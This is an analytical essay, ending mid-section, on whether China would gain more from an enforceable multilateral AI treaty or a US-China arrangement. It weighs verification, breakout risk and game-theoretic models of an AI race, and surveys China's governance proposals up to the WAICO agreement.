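# China's incentives for a multilateral AI treaty or a two-power arrangement with the United States

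## Two ways to govern advanced AI between states

International AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and promises governments use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. The United States and China build the most capable systems, and their governments disagree about who should write the rules. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, Camp and Bachman (2025) compared the two sides' policy statements and found disagreement over the values the rules should express and the role the United Nations should play. China wants the UN to be the main channel. Since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, American officials have shown less interest in multilateral rules and more in staying ahead.

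China's conduct in 2026 partly fits each side of that disagreement. In June Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should not be the property of major countries, according to *AI not owned by major countries* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. In July China and 28 other states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. In September China agreed with the United States to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. A reporter then asked the foreign ministry whether China had moved towards the American model. Guo Jiakun, another spokesperson, replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking with Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible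 attitude* (2026).

China objects to great powers owning AI, but it has begun to discuss AI privately with the United States, the other great power. Whether these two moves conflict depends on what each is for. In judging this, people often confuse the question of how many states take part with the question of whether anyone can enforce the rules.

### Participation and enforcement

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) starts from a standard definition by the political scientist John Ruggie, who describes multilateralism as the coordination of relations among three or more states under general principles of conduct. The definition does not require those principles to have legal force, so a multilateral regime is a set of rules and institutions open to many states, binding or not.

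An enforceable treaty is a binding agreement under which the parties can detect breaches through verification and answer them with agreed consequences. Much AI diplomacy has not produced binding agreements. Natorski describes the commitments that states have negotiated as soft law, meaning promises without legal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, but it still falls short of this definition because it relies largely on those states to supervise themselves and report on what they have done.

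The two questions give four combinations.

| | Without enforcement | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| **Many states** | WAICO (2026) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993); AI has no equivalent |
| **Two states** | Biden–Xi agreement on AI and nuclear weapons (2024) | US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987); AI has no equivalent |

WAICO belongs in the first cell because none of its listed priorities involves inspecting or penalising members. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists these priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: building up members' AI skills and access, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work.

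Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman call this the most significant result of the bilateral talks up to that point. Trump and Xi reached a broader agreement in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. An outsider would struggle to check either promise, because the satellites that can count missile silos cannot show whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved what the software proposed.

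The September dialogue requires even less of the two governments. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which match almost word for word except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" for AI. Both governments pledged to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up the incident channel, but neither accepted a limit on what it may build.

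Existing examples of enforceable agreements come from outside AI. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit declared chemical plants, and any member may demand a short-notice inspection of another. The members can suspend a violator's rights and take grave cases to the UN Security Council. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases while the two countries destroyed a whole class of weapons. But if one side broke the treaty, the other could only raise the breach in a joint commission or withdraw. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned.

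The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding agreement on AI among many states. Natorski describes it as the first international regulation of AI with legal force, and regulators can fine companies that break it. But the Act governs products and firms in the European market, exempts military uses, and does not restrain rival governments.

One complication is that the states that write a rule may not be the same as those that live under it. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and most of the world later joined it. A statement by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, would allow something similar for AI. In October 2026 he said that China and the United States had the responsibility to govern AI well together and to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", as quoted in Xinhua's *China's top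 diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). That could mean that the two countries prepare a text for everyone to negotiate, or that they decide the rules and everyone else signs.

Chinese officials' usual phrase is "true multilateralism". In September, spokesperson Guo explained it as all countries building a framework on broad consensus, in remarks that appear in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). This definition covers who would participate but not how the framework would be enforced.

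### Two kinds of duopoly

In an AI duopoly, only the United States and China have the most advanced systems or set the rules for them. A duopoly can arise in two ways.

One way is for Washington and Beijing to agree between themselves which AI systems anyone may build, who may buy the chips and what other countries may have. This would be an AI version of the older "G2" idea, in which the two countries jointly manage world affairs.

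A two-power arrangement can arise without an agreement. If China and the United States race and every other country falls behind, only they will have the most advanced AI. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes both as seeking a decisive advantage, and Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins".

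The difference between a negotiated duopoly and one that results from a race may be slight for Brazil or Indonesia, since other countries hold the technology either way, but it is large for China. A negotiated duopoly would give Beijing a veto over the common rules, though it would lose standing with the countries it has told that AI belongs to all. A duopoly that results from a race gives China only what it can build for itself, and it might not remain a duopoly, because the United States is ahead. Chinese officials already accuse Washington of trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", ABC News reports.

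### Two kinds of sovereignty

Legal sovereignty is a state's right to be free of outside authority on its territory. Effective sovereignty is its practical ability to decide for itself, without depending on another power or giving way to coercion.

American restrictions on AI chips leave China's legal sovereignty intact, because they give no American official any authority inside China. But they bar China from getting the most advanced chips, which limits what Chinese companies can build and how soon, and to that extent reduces China's effective sovereignty.

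Under an inspected treaty, the United States, China and other states might agree to limit the size of the computing runs that produce new AI models, and to let inspectors into one another's data centres. China would have to admit foreigners to sites that it considers sensitive and answer to an outside body for what its companies did at home. A government that has spent decades resisting outside scrutiny would feel this as a loss, even though in legal doctrine China would have given up nothing, because it had consented and could presumably withdraw. In return, American companies would work under the same limit, and China would have less reason to fear an American system powerful enough to let Washington dictate terms.

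Whether that is a good trade depends on the terms. A limit that locked in today's ranking could reduce the weaker party's effective sovereignty as well as its legal sovereignty, and so could inspectors who passed on what they saw. A pledge without inspection gives up almost no legal sovereignty, but it protects effective sovereignty only as far as each side trusts the other's word.

Companies, as well as foreign governments, could take decisions away from a state. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, each restrict access to their products in China, according to ABC News. Natorski concludes from a survey of AI diplomacy up to mid-2025 that governments still play the decisive part in negotiating and carrying out international commitments, while citing scholars who argue that technology companies now undermine even the most powerful states. That conclusion does not establish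 who would have more power if a company owned a system that its own government could not do without. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said when WAICO was launched that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

A state might also lose effective sovereignty to AI systems that people cannot direct or stop, a risk known as loss of control. Chinese officials refer to this risk in public. In September, for example, Guo called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". If such a system could spread or act through computer networks, one built in California could damage China about as badly as one built in Hangzhou. Each government therefore has a reason to care about the other's safety practices, regardless of who is ahead.

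### Why a lead might matter, and how a treaty could police it

Economists class AI with steam, electricity and computers as a general-purpose technology, one that changes many kinds of work at once. Such technologies have shifted power between states before. Advanced AI might do so faster because it can supply skilled labour that its owner can copy. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as it has chips for, and use them to design weapons, break into or defend networks, run factories, or develop the next generation of AI. Some people expect this last use to make a small lead grow, because the country with the better systems would use each generation to build the next one faster than its rivals.

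Others expect leads to fade because rivals copy methods, staff change jobs, and companies publish models that anyone can download. ABC News reports that Chinese companies are pursuing wide adoption of cheaper, open models and have won customers among American firms, despite the chip restrictions. How much a state should concede for a treaty depends heavily on which of these expectations is right, since a rival's cheating could be decisive if a lead of several months compounds but is only a nuisance if the lead fades.

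Breakout is when one party to an agreement abandons it, secretly or openly, to gain a decisive lead. The word comes from nuclear diplomacy, where "breakout time" is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. American officials defended the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran largely by arguing that it lengthened this time from two or three months to about a year, long enough for other countries to notice and act.

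Verification means checking whether the parties comply. For AI, the main options are inspections of data centres, records of who holds advanced chips, and intelligence such as satellite pictures of new power lines and cooling plants. Chips are the easiest thing to track, because few factories can make the best ones and a large training run needs many thousands of them running for weeks or months. It is harder to know what the chips are doing, because the same machines can run models for customers or train a forbidden one. Better software also lets a developer get more from hardware that inspectors have already counted.

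Verification does not have to be perfect to deter breakout, but it has to be quick enough. If *d* is the time that the other parties need to detect a breach, *r* the time that they need to respond effectively, and *b* the time from the breach to a decisive lead, then the treaty holds up only if

*d* + *r* < *b*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a state cheating on an AI treaty needs nine months to succeed, and that the other states need four months to detect it through inspections and three more to catch up or stop it. They have two months to spare. If a software advance cuts the cheater's time to six months, the same inspections leave them a month too late. This is one reason an AI treaty might need frequent revision, and why a government could favour a treaty in principle but doubt every available draft.

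### Four readings of what China wants

China's leaders have not said how they would trade legal sovereignty against effective sovereignty, or which cell of the table they would choose if they could have only one. Four readings of their preferences compete:

- On the binding-treaty reading, China's interests favour an enforceable treaty among many states.
- On the forum reading, China wants multilateral institutions that it can lead, without intrusive enforcement.
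- On the direct-deal reading, China prefers to settle the important AI questions with Washington.
- On the catch-up reading, China will accept no binding limit while it trails the United States.

These readings overlap in places. Under the catch-up reading, a government could refuse limits now, build forums in the meantime, and become willing to sign a treaty with inspections once it had caught up. The binding-treaty reading is based on China's interests, which its leaders may not see the way an outside analyst does.

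## The case that China gains from an enforceable treaty among many states

The case for a binding treaty starts with China's lag behind the United States in AI. If the United States broke out of an agreement, China would have to respond from a weaker position, and under a two-power deal it would have to do so alone. Under a broader treaty, other states could help China monitor American companies and could punish cheating. The treaty could also replace Washington's current chip controls on China with limits on both countries. In return, China would have to let inspectors into its own data centres.

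Chinese officials have not presented this argument as policy. It is inferred from China's interests and draws mostly on Western research, which usually considers two countries and is often written for American readers. A 2025 commentary in the South China Morning Post comes closest to making the argument about China specifically. Its author urges Xi and Trump to sign a treaty against unsafe AI, expects other countries to follow, and argues that both powers would gain. But the author does not compare a treaty among many states with a deal between two, and the case for an enforceable multilateral treaty depends on that comparison.

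### Why the weaker party has more to fear

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two powers that can keep an agreement on AI or race. An equal agreement is worth 1 to each. Racing is worth

*v* × (1 − *k*) × *w*

where *v* is the value of winning, *k* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and *w* the racer's chance of winning. Losing is worth nothing. Aarne and Petrie think that 1.5 is a reasonable figure for *v* and 10% for *k*.

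If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the laggard, which has a 20% chance, so the laggard should be willing to accept an agreement much worse than an equal one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join.

They admit that it is unrealistic to treat losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, since most governments would rather be conquered by a rival than destroyed by AI. But the result does not depend much on this assumption. If defeat without a catastrophe were worth 0.3, racing would be worth about 0.49 to the laggard, still less than half the value of an equal agreement.

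*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. That argument assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. To be decisive against a nuclear power, the advantage would have to defeat that country's ability to retaliate, which China relies on for its security. Katzke and Futerman conclude that China could rationally see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it.

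American statements give Chinese planners some reason for this fear. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped in 2024 that a coalition of democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In a paper on where the two countries may stand in 2028, Anthropic also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

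Katzke and Futerman then argue that both countries would do better to hold back, and they illustrate this with a game. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two numbers, but their explanation requires this order.) Each country therefore does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each side would cooperate if it were confident enough that the other would too.

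With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other side will hold back is above one in nine. If *t* is that chance, holding back is worth 10*t* and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*). The threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman expect a lone racer to end up in a war, lose control of what it builds, or see its own political system overturned by the few people who control the technology. If a lone racer got 9, each side would need to be more than 50% confident. If it got more than 10, racing would be the better choice even against a rival that was certain to hold back, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

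*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that governments care more about relative capability than about safety, because defeat by a rival seems more immediate than the danger from badly controlled AI. Under this assumption, a government that pauses alone always loses security.

The treaty's design depends on which of these games applies. In a trust dilemma, inspections could be enough, and Katzke and Futerman think there would be little need for enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would also need penalties, because inspections would only reveal that it had been cheated. The case for a binding treaty takes from *The Manhattan Trap* the claim that China should want American restraint, but its demand for enforcement makes more sense if Katzke and Futerman overestimate the harm to a lone racer.

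*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scenario, set in early 2026, in which China is the side asking for limits. An American company working with its government has built a system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to develop far more capable ones, and it threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments agree that China may check that American development is moving slowly. The monitoring applies mostly to the United States, because China has so few chips. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

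Scher and Thiergart offer this as a plausible story, not a forecast, and its date has passed without such a crisis. It is still useful for showing that inspection could favor China, though people usually picture it as something China would have to endure. A country with a small share of the world's chips has fewer sites to open and more to learn from the other side's. The same holds, less starkly, for Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a verified slowdown by both countries. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, China would know where almost all American chips were.

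Neither arrangement needs a third country to begin. In Scher and Thiergart's story, China gets Washington to accept its terms by threatening war. This is dangerous, and few governments would want to do it again each time the treaty needed revising.

### A guaranteed share or a gamble

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a reason China and the United States might both prefer a deal to a race. Each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both could accept this, because a country would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of having all of them.

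On average, the two options give the same share. The guarantee is better only if each additional slice of power is worth less than the one before. That assumption seems reasonable for a government that mainly wants to survive and run its own country, since the first slice might secure its independence and the last would only let it dominate others. The assumption would not hold for a government that wanted dominance for its own sake.

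One way to express this is to set the value of a share equal to its square root. A guaranteed 20% share is then worth 0.447, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. A country with a 20% chance of winning would prefer even a guaranteed 5% share to the gamble.

A promise by the winner to share would be hard to enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has an incentive to share. If its advantage were decisive, nobody could make it keep the promise, however many states had signed the treaty. An agreement that protected China would have to work earlier, by stopping either China or the United States from reaching that position unnoticed. The argument therefore supports limits on development, with inspections, more than it supports promises about what the winner will do.

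China also has a reason not to delay a treaty. The United States would accept a guaranteed outcome instead of risking a race only while it thought it might lose. If American officials became sure of winning, they would have much less reason to offer China anything.

### What other states would add

The argument so far is a reason for China to want a deal with Washington. It supports a treaty among many states only if including other states would make American cheating less likely or less damaging.

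China's ability to deter American cheating by itself depends on what it could gain by restarting its own AI programme. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause their most advanced AI work. A country that discovers cheating can restart its programme or keep waiting. Restarting costs money and adds to the risk of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only if the country expects to win back enough control over the outcome. The paper's example assumes that each side would expect half. If the other numbers stay the same, restarting stops being worthwhile for a country that expects less than a third. If China were in that position, its threat to race again would not be credible, and an American government that knew this would have little to fear from being caught.

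Gan chose the numbers for illustration, and China might well expect more than a third. But the clearest reason for a weaker party to distrust a two-power deal is that it has few ways to punish a violation. Short of threatening force, it could only resume a race it was already losing or withhold goods. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) describes how China did the latter, restricting critical minerals and rare earths in response to American chip controls.

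Some other states are better placed than China to enforce a treaty against the United States. The most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and the factories that make them need Dutch machines. If the countries that supply the chips and machines agreed in advance to cut off anyone who broke the treaty, American companies would face a penalty that China could not impose. It is hard to be confident that these countries would do so, because most of them depend on the United States for their defence. China also does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as one. The case for including many states is therefore much stronger if they include suppliers that would act against the United States.

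It is easier to see how other states could contribute to monitoring. A pact that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss data centres that American companies build elsewhere. The Cairo Review mentions several AI infrastructure deals from Trump's trip to the Middle East in May 2025. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a developer could spread a large training run across many small sites. A government could probably hide a site with 5,000 advanced chips, which uses about 6 megawatts, roughly as much power as 5,500 American homes. They recommend tracking chips from the factories instead, which requires help from the countries where the factories are.

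More members could also spread the cost of monitoring. Gan finds that an agreement can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than that country gains from cooperating. Monitoring has to keep improving because computing power grows during the pause, so a country that cheats could reach its goal sooner. In Gan's main example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start of the agreement but only 5.7 months two years later. Cooperation stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, cooperation would last almost 32 months, and if it were twice as expensive, the agreement could not start.

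Gan's model includes only two countries, but other members would reduce the cost in the same way if they paid half of the inspection bill. The figures also concern cheating by the country that is behind. China fears cheating by the leader, and for that case Gan assumes the victim has 12 months to respond. Gan adds that this period could become the tighter limit if growing computing power shortened it too.

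China might want more monitoring than Gan's example requires. In that example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a cheat who tried anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared for its independence would want a higher chance of catching one, which means more inspectors on both sides.

The remaining benefits are political. An American president who left a bilateral deal would break a promise only to a rival, which might even be popular, but leaving a broad treaty would also break promises to allies and customers. Beijing might also find inspection easier to accept if every member with large data centres had to allow it and the inspectors did not work for Washington.

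Equal rules would also matter to China for a more practical reason, since the South China Morning Post commentary argues that a treaty would let governments manage computing power "on equal terms" in place of the American chip controls. China would have to insist that the treaty replace the controls, or it might be subject to both.

### A worked example

The following illustrative numbers show what has to be true for the treaty to be the better choice. They are not estimates of how China's leaders think or of how likely any outcome is.

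Suppose that a duopoly gives China 50% of the power and benefits that come from advanced AI, unless the United States breaks out, which happens with probability *p*. A treaty gives China only 35%, because more countries take part. The treaty fails with probability *q*, and China loses *c* to inspection. China gets nothing if either arrangement fails, and the value of a share is its square root.

| | Duopoly | Treaty among many states |
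|---|---|---|
| China's share if the arrangement holds | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Value of that share | 0.707 | 0.592 |
| Chance of failure | *p* = 0.4 | *q* = 0.1 |
| Expected value to China | 0.424 | 0.532 − *c* |

China prefers the treaty if

(1 − *q*) × 0.592 − *c* > (1 − *p*) × 0.707

With the chances of failure in the table, this is true if *c* is below about 0.108. China would accept a smaller share and moderate inspection in exchange for a safer arrangement.

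If *q* equals *p*, however, the duopoly is better at any value of *p* below 1, even when inspection costs nothing, because China would give up part of its share for no added protection. The argument therefore depends entirely on better enforcement. Adding parties helps only if it lowers the chance of failure, and a treaty like WAICO, with many members and no inspections, would not meet that condition.

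The improvement has to be fairly large. With free inspection and a 40% chance of an American breakout, the treaty must fail less than about 28% of the time. That limit would drop to about 14% if China valued power in direct proportion to its share, so the case for the treaty depends heavily on MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about guarantees. If the chance of a breakout is below about 16%, China should choose the duopoly even over a treaty that never fails.

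The example may overstate the duopoly's value to China, since the weaker of two powers might get less than half. If China's share were 40%, it could tolerate an inspection cost of up to about 0.153.

*c* is the hardest number to judge, and it includes the secrets that inspectors might learn. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on their work, expect this problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI work and countries could keep its computers apart from those their armed forces use. Their argument is less reassuring if developers can use many small sites, as Scher and Thiergart expect.

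### A frozen lead

A treaty could leave China permanently behind. In Gan's pause, both countries stop improving their systems and the gap between them stays the same. Dave Friedman makes a similar objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, where he argues that a deal preserving a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment".

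*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) provides the best formal support for this objection. It models a frontrunner and a laggard who each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions, which the paper calls "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, the reverse of what the binding-treaty reading predicts.

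Their formulas show that the frontrunner can be much more willing to pause than the laggard. One example is a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about the technology, in which the frontrunner has an 80% chance of winning if both pause. The frontrunner will pause whenever the laggard does, but the laggard will pause only if it believes that losing control of AI would be at least 1.8 times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

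The laggard is so reluctant because the pause in this model is temporary and does not change who is likely to win afterwards. By pausing, the laggard gives up its best chance of overtaking the frontrunner and gets only safety in return. If the loser could count on keeping half of the prize, the laggard's threshold would fall from 1.8 to about 0.4. Under this model, China therefore has a good reason to reject a pause alone, but it could ask for a treaty that sets a ceiling both countries may reach, or that guarantees access to the benefits, instead of freezing each country where it stands.

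Plan A takes roughly this approach. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026) that the plan would let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier. Friedman answers that the concessions that would attract Beijing are the most likely to make Washington refuse. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A at only 5–20%.

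Friedman is probably right that this is the main obstacle, though it affects whether China can get the treaty more than whether China should want it. Aarne and Petrie's model suggests what would remove it. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would join an equal agreement if it thought a race had more than a one-in-six chance of ending in catastrophe. If the United States thought the risk was lower than that, China would have to accept worse terms to get it to join, and at some point those terms might again include freezing the American lead.

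Shared fear of losing control of AI would help China as well as the rest of the world. Some Chinese scientists express that fear strongly. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Zeng is a scholar, and his warning does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

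### More members and American withdrawal

Adding members might make enforcement worse, but most members of a broad treaty would add little to the AI race because they could not build superintelligence themselves. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a pause harder to sustain, because earlier work on AI races found that more competitors increase the pressure to cut corners. That finding concerns countries that could build superintelligence.

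Extra members could still slow the response. A hundred governments might argue for months over whether a breach had happened, and Washington could pressure those that depended on it. Under the earlier condition for a stable treaty, *d* + *r* < *b*, extra members may shorten *d*, the time to detect a breach, but lengthen *r*, the time to respond. A treaty could limit the delay by giving inspectors fixed powers and making some penalties automatic, so members would not have to vote on each case. Scher and Thiergart add that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries would reduce the number of governments whose cooperation was essential. China may be best served by a treaty with many signatories in which a dozen or so countries do most of the enforcing.

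The United States could also leave a broad AI treaty, which would presumably let members withdraw. It withdrew from the missile treaty in 2019. If Washington would leave a broad treaty as readily as a bilateral deal, then *q* is close to *p*, and China gains very little in return for accepting inspections and a smaller share.

Open withdrawal, unlike secret cheating, at least takes no time to detect. A notice period would also give China and the other members a chance to prepare. Kokotajlo suggests also destroying the data centres built during the agreement if it breaks down, so that the race would not restart with far more computing power than before. This would leave China safer than if the race resumed at a higher speed, but it would return both countries roughly to where they began, with the United States ahead.

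This argument assumes that Beijing takes the possibility of an American breakout seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accept somewhat weaker models in the meantime, and try to win by using AI across its economy. A government comfortable with this plan presumably would not expect a short American lead to become decisive. A Cairo Review article by someone who works on Chinese technology policy suggests that officials in Beijing know about the American idea of a decisive advantage but have probably not thought through its implications.

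*Beyond the AI race*, a commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, presents WAICO and a Chinese offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries as signs that China wants to widen access to AI instead of racing for supremacy. If China's leaders do think that leads in AI fade, they would consider a decisive breakout unlikely. In the worked example, the treaty is a bad bargain for them if they put the chance of a breakout below about 16%.

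## The case that China wants multilateral forums without enforcement

A government that doubts that an American breakout is likely has less reason to accept inspections, but it can still gain from multilateral bodies. China can use them to spread its technical standards, win votes at the UN, find customers for its AI and look more generous than the United States. On this reading, these are the main things China wants from AI governance, and it wants them without letting outsiders inspect its data centres or penalise its companies.

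The worked example was evidence against a treaty without enforcement because China gave up part of its share in exchange for the treaty. China gives up far less for a forum. In 2026, it hosted an international organisation and opened talks with Washington while still racing to develop AI.

### What China gains

A technical standard might specify how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, or how AI systems from different companies exchange data. Most standards are voluntary, but governments often copy them into regulations. Jianyun Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), describes governments doing this with recommendations from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. Companies that already meet such a standard can sell their products unchanged, while competitors have to adapt theirs.

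In *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, Mok (2025) argues that China wants AI standards to come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) because governments lead it. Internet standards mostly come from bodies in which engineers, companies and civil society groups have a say. Mok writes that China has tried for decades to put governments in charge of internet standards too, and that the Trump administration's hostility to international bodies gives China an opportunity.

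Forums could also bring China votes in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expects China to build agreement among WAICO's members and then use it to coordinate their positions at the UN. The 37 states that have signed WAICO's founding agreement make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, but they may not vote together. In the ITU's 2022 leadership election, China backed a Russian candidate who lost to an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, by 139 votes to 25.

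China's offer to developing countries is mostly training, cheap models and help with infrastructure. It co-chairs a UN group on AI capacity-building with Zambia and has set up joint AI centres with Laos and with the BRICS group of emerging economies. Basu points out that partner countries benefit, but that China would probably keep some control over the technology. For example, a Chinese language model might censor discussion of the right to protest wherever people used it.

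Such programmes may spread Chinese rules more effectively than a negotiated text would. Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies suggests in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that norms could spread with models and infrastructure. A health ministry that trains its staff on Chinese systems and builds its records around them has a practical reason to accept the safety tests and data rules that come with them, even if no treaty requires it to.

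American policy makes the Chinese offer look better. In July 2025 the White House published a plan called "Winning the Race", and three days later China published one about international cooperation. At a summit in New Delhi in early 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the United States wanted the world to use American AI from the chips up. Blablová adds that American rules change quickly, noting that the United States briefly required export licences before foreigners could use Anthropic's models. China may therefore seem the more predictable supplier. An Asian diplomat said China presents itself as "speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind", according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

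Enforcement would add little to these benefits, and it could be especially harmful to China. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in the CEIAS collection that China's idea of multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls its own digital space without outside interference. Inspectors who examined how a Chinese company trained and tested a model might learn how the company censors the model's answers or what work it does for the police. Beijing could try to limit inspections to computing power, but it would have to trust other governments not to ask for more later.

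### What China proposed from 2023 to 2026

China's main proposals have become more ambitious as institutions, but they still ask very little of the states that support them.

| | What it obliges states to do | What it contains on sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| **Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023)** | Nothing. It urges governments to cooperate, to test AI according to risk and to discuss an international institution under the UN. | Suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve. |
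| **UN General Assembly resolution on capacity-building (July 2024)** | Nothing. It encourages states to help developing countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure. | It links AI and development to national sovereignty. |
| **Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025)** | Nothing. It lists thirteen areas for cooperation, including safety and data, with the UN as the main channel. | It includes respect for sovereignty among its principles. |
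| **White paper on global governance (June 2026)** | Nothing. It is a statement of Chinese policy. | Its title uses the language of Xi's 2025 Global Governance Initiative, which puts sovereign equality first. |
| **WAICO agreement (July 2026)** | Members pay annual contributions and take part in a common organisation. | The organisation respects national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". |

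The 2023 Initiative invokes sovereignty mainly to object to other countries' conduct. It opposes using AI to interfere in a state's internal affairs and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, an obvious reference to American chip controls. SESEC identifies a second principle in it, that AI should be a global public good developed under the UN. Together the two principles would entitle a country to receive AI and to decide for itself how to govern it. They do not specify a country's obligations to its neighbours if it builds dangerous AI.

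The General Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution by consensus, so not even the United States opposed it. That was a diplomatic success for China, but a text that called for inspections would probably not have passed so easily. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and governments face no penalty for ignoring them.

Li Qiang, China's premier, announced the 2025 Action Plan in Shanghai along with a proposal for a new organisation, but gave few details about how the organisation would work. When China launched its white paper on global governance in June 2026, Wang Yi said that the government was speeding up preparations and that all parties were welcome to join (Zhao 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). States signed the founding agreement a month later.

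China took less than a year to turn a proposal into a signed international agreement. This is some evidence that China wants forums without enforcement, because it had the diplomatic capacity to produce a treaty text and used it to create an organisation for cooperation. It is weaker evidence that China would reject enforcement in every setting. The 2023 Initiative supports discussing an international institution to govern AI and does not rule out giving it real powers.

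### What the WAICO agreement requires

The agreement's text was not public when states signed it, as András Hárs noted two days later in Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026). By August, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, could examine it article by article.

Article 2 gives WAICO four broad purposes:

- to develop AI that is centred on people and available to all;
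- to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment;
- to narrow the gap in access to AI;
- to address AI's risks collectively.

Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI. The functions it gives the organisation include training, matching suppliers with users, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

Because WAICO is restricted to civilian AI, its members could not use it to deal directly with the danger of a decisive American military advantage. They could discuss the safety of civilian models, some of which also have military uses, but the agreement sets no limit on how powerful those models may become.

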